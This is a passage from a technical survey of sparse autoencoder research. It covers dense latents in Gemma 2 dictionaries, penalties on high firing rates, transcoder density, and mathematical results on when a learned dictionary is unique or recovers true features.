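If one latent in a pair cancels the other, both must fire on the same token, whereas latents that represent the two halves of a line never fire together. In an earlier workshop version of their study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun and her co-authors report that paired latents never fire on the same token. This favours the line explanation, at least in the dictionaries they examined. Gao and colleagues' pairs came from other dictionaries, so some of them could still be errors.

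In the workshop version, dense latents were also unusually similar to the dictionary's constant vector. That would make sense if they represent quantities present on every token, because the constant can supply the average amount and the pair of latents can add to it or subtract from it.

Antipodal pairs use two latents for one quantity, and anyone who interprets them separately may miss the connection. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (listed in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*) proposes signed activations, which let one latent cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low".

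### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then tried to interpret the dense latents in Google's public JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using the version with 16,384 latents at each layer. They describe six classes of dense latents, with an automatic test for each.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop |
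| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder row's length lies in the ten directions with the least effect on the next-token scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | A score (AUC) above 0.75 for predicting the latent's firing from whether the token is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
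| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most |

Some dense latents track a token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. To find them, the researchers ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured the residual stream along each dense latent's direction. They didn't use the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction carries information even when the latent is below its threshold. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph latents don't respond to extra newlines inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. It would plausibly be useful for a model to have this information available on every token, since the length of a sentence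 so far, for example, helps predict a full stop.

Context-binding latents, found in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text, and what they seem to represent changes from one text to the next. At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 form an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. A language model asked to explain 7541 gave specific answers, such as a particular book series, when its five examples came from a single text, but vague ones, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when they came from five different texts.

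Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by steering. They gave Gemma 2 2B the beginning of a text, removed the pair's directions from the last token's vector during generation, and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one latent or the other. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes from the unsteered continuation went the intended way, compared with the roughly half we would expect if the direction made no difference.

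The judge then compared the same continuations with passages from other texts that had activated the latents. For the 11 best pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. The researchers suggest that these directions work like registers, holding the current topic instead of standing for one fixed topic. No single label for such a latent would be right in every text, which would be a serious problem for a dictionary of features. However, any continuation is likely to resemble its own text more than others, so some of the rise would probably occur with ordinary latents too. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that the latents represent something general that people find hard to name.

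**Nullspace.** The unembedding matrix at the end of the model turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores but contain much of the vector's length. At layer 25, 0.4% of latents have at least a fifth of their encoder row in the ten weakest directions. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

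These directions can still affect how confident the model is, because it divides every entry of the residual stream vector by the vector's root mean square before computing the scores. Suppose a vector has two entries and only the first affects the scores. Rescaling turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45) and (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), so a larger second entry shrinks the first. If there are two tokens, and the first entry is added to one token's score and subtracted from the other's, the probability of the favoured token falls from 94% to 85%. The model still favours the same token, but the entropy of its prediction is higher.

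Sun and colleagues checked this by removing the information along individual latents' directions on 10,000 tokens of text. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than a group of 50 random latents did. Removing latent 14325's direction had by far the largest effect. It lowered the entropy, as the example would suggest, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers kept the rescaling at its original value. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

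This is the best evidence that some dense latents correspond to something the model uses. Ratings would be misleading here, because the firing patterns of nullspace latents are hard to interpret and the tokens they promote were mostly rare in training. But other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

**Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular character, whereas the first-letter latents in the absorption experiments respond to the current token. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 are dense, making up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. A latent for C fires on 14% of tokens, while one for words starting with "Cu" fires on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. The broad latents therefore remain alongside the narrow ones, whereas simple splitting would have replaced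 them.

**Meaningful words.** In early layers, some dense latents fire mainly on words that carry content, rather than words like "the" and "in". The researchers tested this on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text labelled by part of speech. They used AUC to measure how well the category predicts firing. For a yes-or-no category, AUC is the average of two shares: of the tokens that activate the latent, the share in the category, and of the other tokens, the share outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and many dense latents scored about 0.8. The researchers assembled the "meaningful word" category because it predicted firing better than narrower categories, such as verbs alone.

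**Principal component.** One antipodal pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Changing the width or L0 didn't remove such latents or add many more. Their meaning isn't obvious, and of the dense latents, they come closest to existing only to reduce the squared error. Most other dense latents lie mostly outside even the top five principal components, so a few high-variance directions can't explain dense latents in general.

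### Changes from layer to layer

The share of dense latents varies in the first five layers, largely because of the latents for meaningful words. It is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear.

The researchers also compared the subspaces spanned by each layer's dense latents, here those that fire on more than 20% of tokens. They measured the median angle between each pair of subspaces, which is near 0 degrees if the two largely overlap and near 90 if they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Randomly chosen non-dense latents gave angles near 90 degrees for every pair of layers. The information carried by dense latents therefore seems to persist through many consecutive layers, where each layer's dictionary captures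 it again.

Noise in individual training runs doesn't easily explain this. But a direction's persistence across layers doesn't show that it matters, because the residual stream carries whatever an early layer writes until a later layer changes it.

### A shared subspace without fixed axes

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and don't claim that every dense latent is meaningful. Some could be noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Their classification also depends on cut-offs they chose for illustration, and nearly all of it comes from one model, with one width and one sparsity setting per layer.

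Even a dense latent with a real source may not match a single feature. Suppose the model represents two properties as coordinates along two perpendicular lines. A dictionary can use those lines as its axes, or it can use axes turned by 45 degrees, which mix the two properties. The number of active latents depends on how often each property has a nonzero value:

| How often each property is nonzero | Active latents, matching axes | Active latents, turned axes |
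|---|---|---|
| On 10% of tokens, independently | 0.20 on average | 0.38 on average |
| On every token | 2 | 2 |

When the properties are rare, the rotated axes are worse, because either property alone activates the latents on both axes. This happens on 19% of tokens, for an average of 0.38 active latents per token. When both properties are always present, both sets of axes need the same number of active latents, so a penalty on that number can't favour the correct set. Sun and colleagues give this as a reason why dense latents may span the model's dense features without aligning with them. They suggest that the latents that correlate with both sentence position and paragraph position are a likely example.

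The results across seeds mostly fit this account. In the workshop version, the individual dense latents changed with the seed, while the dense subspace stayed much the same. Song and colleagues' most frequent latents were reproducible, but only some of those are dense, and the models differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues' position latents also kept reappearing, so at least some dense axes seem to be fixed. This may be because position varies far more than the properties it could mix with, which would favor representing it separately.

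### Penalising high firing rates

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents by changing the loss. The work is part of a longer post that mainly reports disappointing results on a detection task.

Because the latents' densities add up to L0, a penalty on L0 doesn't distinguish between one latent that fires on half of all tokens and 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training will keep it. Their penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the density. With $\hat\omega_i$ for the share of tokens in a training batch on which latent $i$ fires, it is

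$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the width, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $\omega_0$ is the density at which the added term becomes as large as the original one. A latent far below $\omega_0$ gets nearly the same penalty as before. The researchers considered penalising only the squares but rejected this because it would barely penalise rare latents. Firing rates would then bunch around the average, and the dictionary would lose its rarest latents as well as its most frequent ones.

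They trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and had little visible effect on the rest of the distribution, especially at 0.1. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries, so dense latents are not essential for good reconstruction.

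Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should weight each latent's interpretability rating by how often it fires. Otherwise, a few uninterpretable latents can account for much of the activity but hardly affect the average. Suppose 100 latents each fire on half of all tokens and have a rating of 0.1, while 99,900 latents each fire on 0.05% of tokens and have a rating of 0.9. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is only 0.50 because about half of the latents active on a typical token are low-rated.

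No method was clearly best by the plain average, and the JumpReLU variants scored slightly lower than the others. When the ratings were weighted, dictionaries trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU ones. Gated dictionaries seemed best at low L0. Ratings generally fell as L0 rose, but with the new penalty they started to rise again above a certain L0. The researchers can't explain this increase.

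### Whether the penalty splits dense latents

The new dictionaries have higher ratings but may not describe the model better. Smith and colleagues list several doubts, including that dense latents may represent meaningful directions nobody has interpreted yet. They also worry that the penalty may simply split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

The formula makes this a real possibility. Suppose several latents take turns writing the same direction, so that together they still fire on half of all tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\omega_0 = 0.1$, their penalties are:

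| How the latents cover half of all tokens | Contribution to L0 | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent with a density of 50% | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 5 latents with a density of 10% each | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 50 latents with a density of 1% each | 0.5 | 0.55 |

All three versions could reconstruct the vectors equally well, so the new loss favours dividing the latent as finely as the dictionary's width allows. The ordinary L0 penalty is the same for all three.

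The divisions would probably follow some other property, such as topic, rather than the dense property itself. A latent fires whenever its encoder's score exceeds a threshold, so a latent that depends only on position can fire on everything after a certain point, but not on just the middle of a text. For each latent to fire less often while together they still cover the full range of positions, the latents have to depend on something else as well. One might represent late positions in news articles and another late positions in code. The dictionary would then contain combinations of position and topic, even if the model represents the two separately. This is the composition problem from the comparison of widths, caused here by a penalty on density rather than on the number of active latents.

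A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post similarly objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or parts of a multidimensional feature, in which case we would expect them to fire often and look uninterpretable. Splitting them could then move the dictionary further from the model's features even as its ratings improve. The commenter also saw no principled reason to penalise the spread of firing rates, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties at least relate to the length of the code needed to describe the activations.

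The researchers replied that it was quite plausible that something like this was happening, and that they had shared the method as an idea for others to build on. They argued that unprincipled changes to a loss are acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The commenter agreed in general but doubted that automated ratings do this.

Sun and colleagues also regard their findings as a challenge to penalties of this kind, and would prefer methods that reserve part of the dictionary for dense subspaces. Their evidence is strongest for the position and entropy directions. They couldn't explain most dense latents, and for those a penalty might be removing noise or splitting something real into several rarer latents. Smith and colleagues suggest that the right loss may need to distinguish these cases, which firing rate alone can't do. Researchers could test for splitting by checking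 whether the rarer latents in a penalised dictionary share directions and have the same effects on the model's output, as Zhang and Wang did for a pair of near-duplicates.

### Density in transcoders

Very little published work measures density in transcoders. The most direct evidence comes from a note by Chen and Batson, who inspected the ten densest latents of the 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found plausible interpretations for six. Several respond to basic properties of text, such as content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence could or couldn't end.

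The researchers were surprised to find interpretable dense latents in such a wide dictionary, because they expected feature splitting to have broken them into rarer latents. Finding them made the researchers suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. This is a guess based on ten latents in one transcoder, and the note describes no interventions to test the interpretations. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

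The ten latents didn't form antipodal pairs. Chen and Batson joined each latent's decoder vectors for all layers into one vector, then calculated the cosine similarity between latents. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and the other for tokens that might end one, had a similarity of only −0.14.

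This difference from autoencoders makes sense, because a transcoder latent represents a step of computation. An autoencoder has to reconstruct an activation's position along a line, so it needs a latent for each direction. A transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input, and opposite inputs need not produce opposite outputs. For instance, the MLP might make a capital letter more likely after a possible sentence ending and do something unrelated elsewhere.

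In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoders with neurons, the latents that match single neurons fired far more often than the others. This is some indirect evidence that a transcoder's activity, like an autoencoder's, can be concentrated in a small part of its dictionary. Most neurons in an MLP are active on any given token, so some of the transcoder's frequent latents may fire often because the neurons they copy do.

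## Mathematical results on when a dictionary is unique

When two training runs disagree, either training failed to find the best dictionary or no single best one exists. Mathematics can help separate these cases. Suppose every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the model's features and $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. We can then ask whether the best dictionary consists of those same directions, up to order and scale.

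### When a sparse code is unique

Even if we know the dictionary, a vector can have several codes. If two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with $k$ active latents, produce the same vector, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Codes with $k$ active latents are therefore unique if every group of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. This is called the spark condition, because the spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of directions.

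In the earlier example of the plane, the directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Any two are linearly independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, as the several codes for the vector (1, 1) showed.

Any 769 directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream are dependent, so the condition can hold only up to $k = 384$. Most dictionaries use far fewer active latents than that. However, they reconstruct only approximately, so their directions also have to be far from dependent. The classical requirement is the restricted isometry property, which must hold for every $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries:

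$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

A small $\delta$ means that the directions in any small group are nearly perpendicular to each other. Nobody can check this directly for a large dictionary, because there are too many groups: more than $10^{96}$ with 4,096 latents and 40 active.

These conditions apply to a known dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the dictionary is also unique if the codes are varied enough and we know both its width and the number of active features. Those proofs don't show that an autoencoder will find that dictionary.

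These results also assume that activations are sums of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, examine when a trained network would have such activations. They study a classifier whose correct output probabilities depend on the features through a linear map and a softmax. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that map, the part of its best representation that affects the output is linear in the features. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In their simulations, a dictionary learned without labels matched the true features with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one feature was active at a time, and the match got worse as more were active. They think the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process generates real data.

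### A definition based on repeated training

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the question of true features by comparing training runs. Let two autoencoders of the same kind, trained independently on unlimited data, have encoders $f$ and $f'$ and decoders $D$ and $D'$. The model is nearly identifiable if

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\,\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

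for almost every input $x$, where $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition is informative only if the two tolerances are small, since any two bounded models satisfy it with large ones.

The definition covers codes as well as directions because two encoders can use the same directions and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs within the same error but activates different latents on some inputs. Their result doesn't show that every dictionary has this problem.

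They propose three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

- The activation function keeps the $k$ scores that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs. One latent can then cover both halves of a line, which removes the need for antipodal pairs.
- A penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together.
- The encoder runs five rounds, each of which corrects the scores using the code from the round before.

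The penalty is based on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of dot products between the directions in a group $S$:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

For two directions with cosine similarity $c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so $R = c^2$. Checking every group is impossible, so training applies the penalty to the $2k$ highest-scoring latents on each input.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs nearly agree if the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data, the reconstruction error is small on almost every input, and the codes are varied enough. Any disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

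The condition on variety excludes hierarchies, because it requires that for every latent, some pair of inputs shares that latent and no other. If a latent for "short" fires only when the latent for "starts with S" does, any two inputs that share the "short" latent also share the "starts with S" latent. A dictionary with absorption can meet the condition, because its "short" latent fires without the "starts with S" latent. Two runs could therefore meet all the conditions and learn the same dictionary with absorption.

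### A training method with a recovery proof

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, compare the learned latents with true features instead. Each input in their statistical model is a sum of a few features with nonnegative strengths, and the number of features per input stays fixed as the total number $n$ grows. The features' directions must be nearly perpendicular, and each feature must be reasonably strong on average when it is present. Features must also rarely occur together. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

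They first prove that these conditions identify the features. Any other dictionary that satisfies them either contains nearly the same directions or splits a feature into several directions whose weighted sum is close to the original. Feature splitting is therefore an acceptable ambiguity under their definition.

Chen and colleagues' training method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's constant term until the latent fires at a chosen frequency. It uses no sparsity penalty. They prove that the method recovers every feature, meaning that for each feature, at least one latent's direction comes arbitrarily close to it.

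The proof uses a simplified version of the method in which the feature directions are random, the constant terms stay fixed, and the autoencoder's output is so small that the latents don't influence each other's training. Fixing the constant terms has a limited effect because the scores stay close to a normal distribution, so a fixed threshold gives a nearly fixed firing rate.

In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the limit on co-occurrence was 1/√256, or about 6%. The share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit.

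The limit is strict for a language model. Under superposition, a model with 768 dimensions has at least 769 features, so its limit is at most 3.6%. With a million features, the limit is 0.1%. A feature that is present on 10% of tokens, independently of the others, exceeds both limits because it is also present on 10% of the inputs that contain any other feature. Hierarchies also violate the condition, since "starts with S" is present every time "short" is. The proof therefore doesn't apply to data with dense features or hierarchies, the two cases where real dictionaries cause the most trouble.

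### Recovery when features are often active

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The result applies to features that are independent and equally rare, where any that overlap point partly or completely away from each other, in opposing pairs or regular polygons. The autoencoder has no bias terms and uses the same weights to encode and decode.

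The failure is in the activations. The true directions $W$ do minimise the reconstruction error, but the encoder then returns $\sigma(W^{\top}Wx)$ instead of the true strengths $x$. Two of the paper's examples show how this goes wrong:

| Directions in the plane | True strengths | Activation vector | Latents' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
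| Three directions 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.3) | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the first example, the second and third features mostly cancel. The second feature is the strongest, but its latent fires less strongly than the first feature's. The reconstruction is still perfect. No method could find the true strengths from this vector alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

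The encoder partly causes the error in the second example. A code of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would rebuild the vector exactly and show that the second feature is present. But the encoder scores each latent in a single step, and interference from the first direction cancels the second latent's score. An encoder that works in several rounds, like the one Nelson and colleagues propose, can in principle correct for this interference.

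Cui and colleagues prove that both problems disappear in the limit where an input almost never contains more than one feature. If the dictionary also has exactly as many latents as there are features, the solution is unique. Language models are probably far from this limit, since their dictionaries typically have dozens of latents active per token.

As in the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension, opposing features are misread only when both are present. A dense feature is active on many inputs, so it can often cause a rare feature in the same dimension to be misread.

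A dense feature can still be recovered. The first feature in the first example has a dimension to itself, so its latent gives the right value however often it is active. A language model could likewise have separate dimensions for its most frequent features. The theory doesn't cover this mix of frequent and rare features well, because it assumes that all features are equally rare.

### Conditions on any optimal dictionary

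The results so far assume that sparse features generated the data. Dorrell (2026) drops this assumption in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. He studies dictionaries trained with squared error and an L1 penalty, and derives conditions they must meet if no small change would lower the loss.

One condition constrains the angle $\theta$ between the decoder directions of two latents. It divides the second latent's activation by its average and subtracts 1, so that −1 means silent. The value of $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest results on inputs where the first latent is silent.

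For two rare, independent latents, the collected values run from −1 to well above 1, so any angle is allowed. If the first latent instead represents dogs and the second represents labradors, the labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is. The only collected value is then −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be exactly 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both as separate latents. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by producing latents that don't fire together.

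A related condition limits what a dictionary can leave out. If a dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular in the model.

Dorrell also solves the case of a single quantity that varies along a line. With a small penalty, the optimal code under this loss uses one latent if the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of inputs. If the quantity is denser than that, the optimal code uses two latents pointing in opposite directions (an antipodal pair). This is because the best constant term is the median. When more than half of the data is at the lowest value, the median is too, and one direction reaches everything else.

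He checked the pairwise condition on a ReLU dictionary for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text used for training, none of about 14 million pairs violated it. The latents tested therefore included no pair like dog and labrador, although language is full of such hierarchies. Their absence doesn't show that GPT-2 doesn't represent them, since the loss would remove such pairs from the dictionary anyway. Some pairs violated the condition on code and on French or German text. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being the best one.

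### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may not be single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) found that in Mistral-7B, an open language model, activations for the days of the week lie on a ring, as do those for the months. Moving an activation around the ring changes which days or months the model predicts. A position on a ring takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent it.

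We can calculate how many latents a circle needs if only one fires at a time. Let the circle have radius 1 and place $N$ latents at equal angles around it. The worst point lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The best a single latent can do is reach the nearest point on its own line, which leaves an error of $\sin(\pi/N)$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, we need

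$$N \ge \frac{\pi}{\arcsin \varepsilon}$$

| Largest error allowed, as a share of the radius | Latents needed | Latents needed if activations can be negative |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 32 | 16 |
| 1% | 315 | 158 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires about ten times as many latents. The count roughly halves if activations can be negative, because each latent then covers two opposite points.

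Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this to a feature that fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, when at most $k$ latents can fire for it and $k$ is less than $d$. The number of latents needed is at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent the exponent is $d - 1$, so at an error of 10% each extra dimension multiplies the power term by ten. This is the sense in which splitting is exponential in the dimension. With two active latents and three dimensions, the exponent is only ½.

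If $k$ is at least $d$ and activations can be negative, $d$ latents can reconstruct the feature exactly. With nonnegative activations, three latents are enough for a circle, as in the example of the two runs. A dictionary that allows enough active latents therefore does not have to split the feature.

An L1 penalty still rewards splitting. Suppose two perpendicular latents span a plane, and the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm. The penalty shrinks each activation by $\lambda$, so a point with two large positive coordinates leaves an error of $(\lambda, \lambda)$. A new latent along the diagonal has a dot product of $\lambda\sqrt{2}$ with this error. Activating it slightly reduces the error term at a rate of $\lambda\sqrt{2}$ and raises the penalty at a rate of only $\lambda$, so adding the latent lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove the same for any direction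 in the subspace other than the original axes, as long as the penalty isn't too large. The argument doesn't cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

The covering theorem also assumes that the feature fills a region of its subspace, which the days of the week may not do. If their activations form seven tight clusters, seven latents can represent them, and adding more helps little. Continuous quantities are more likely to keep splitting as the dictionary widens. Ages, for example, lie along a curve in the same model. But a curve is one-dimensional even if it bends through many dimensions, so the number of latents needed to represent it grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for the circle.

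In a standard autoencoder for Mistral-7B, the researchers selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the selected latents' activity on those words. A researcher who examined one latent at a time could easily miss the ring. This is a reason to use small subspaces as units instead of single directions.

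A ring doesn't prove that the feature is multidimensional, though. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can form a curved shape if their activations are correlated, and recover such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents.

### A theory of single-direction features

Peng and colleagues assume that each feature is a single direction, derive predictions from this assumption and test them. They also assume that there are $M$ features with at most $K$ active at once, that different sparse codes produce different activations, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. Any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ active latents.

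The apparent conflict with the coloured shapes arises because each colour and shape there was either present or absent, which let one latent per combination reduce the number active from two to one. If "blue" and "square" vary in strength, one latent for blue squares covers only one ratio between them. No finite dictionary can cover every ratio this way, so using one latent per combination no longer gives an exact code.

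Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so a second theorem covers narrow dictionaries. It assumes the dictionary uses the right $K$, its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and no feature always accompanies another. A dictionary of width $m$ then recovers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. This guarantee can be weak. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. For a width of 131,072, that number is only 362 times an unknown constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

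A third theorem allows simple hierarchies, in which each parent has two children. It guarantees latents that fire in the right places but not latents with the right directions. With $p$ and $c$ for the directions of a parent and child, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ for their strengths,

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the right-hand side describes the same vector with different directions but the same firing pattern. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. If the two strengths are equal and $\lambda = -1$, the parent's latent is zero whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be strongly present while its parent is weak, since the parent's latent would then need a negative activation. It is unclear whether features in language models satisfy this assumption.

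The theory predicts that many latents persist as dictionaries get wider, that dictionaries trained on different text share latents, and that very wide dictionaries contain both parent and child latents. The researchers tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in all five wider dictionaries. Matching latents by activation gave a share of 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the median was 1%.

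The third prediction also held on average. Latents at every level of three known hierarchies were most accurate at the two largest widths. For the prefix "a", the best latent got worse as dictionaries widened, then recovered. At a width of 2,048, a latent that points mostly along the "a" direction fired on 24% of the "ab" examples, while its counterpart in the widest dictionary fired on 95%. But the dip disappeared when the narrower dictionaries used as many active latents as the widest. This suggests that having too few active latents (a low L0) caused much of the splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results.

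Peng and colleagues also found about 115,000 parent-child pairs in the widest dictionary for one of the models, whereas Dorrell found none in the GPT-2 dictionary. The different losses could explain this. An L1 penalty grows with every activation, so turning off a redundant parent always reduces it, while TopK with enough active latents has no such incentive. The models and the methods for identifying pairs also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which theory describes language models better.

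### Which assumptions researchers have checked

Nelson and colleagues measured overlap and agreement directly on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Agreement on codes is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Overlap $R$ | Similarity of matched directions | Agreement on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
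| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With signed activations | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With signed activations and overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For TopK, an agreement of 0.398 means that two runs share roughly 23 of the 40 latents active on a token, even though the matched directions have an average similarity of 0.81. Signed activations helped most. The penalty reduced overlap as intended, but agreement on codes fell. That agreement rose only when a separate search algorithm, rather than the encoder, chose the codes. The version with all three changes had the best reconstruction but the worst agreement, although its agreement was almost perfect on synthetic data with random directions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

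These measurements don't contradict the theorem, because the autoencoders don't meet its conditions. Their reconstruction errors are about 15–18% of the vectors' squared length. The theorem also requires a bound on the worst group that occurs, and $R$ is only an average.

Researchers can't check assumptions about how often true features occur together without knowing what those features are, but the firing rates of latents give a rough indication. If even a few of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B correspond to features, those features occur with others too often for Chen and colleagues' proof to apply. The evidence for atomic features comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

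## Trials of training methods meant to reduce splitting and instability

Absorption lowers the ordinary training loss, so better optimisation alone won't remove it. Several groups have therefore changed the loss, the structure of the dictionary or the starting weights. They tested most of these methods on small models, often using scores that measure something close to what the new loss rewards.

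### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and makes the first ones reconstruct the input without help from the rest. A dictionary with 65,536 latents might have to do this with its first 2,048 latents, then with its first 8,192, and so on up to the full width. The loss in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds up the errors:

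$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term revives dead latents. For language models, BatchTopK still limits the number of active latents.

Ordinary dictionaries for a small language model trained on children's stories show the problem this method is meant to solve. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fires on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent.

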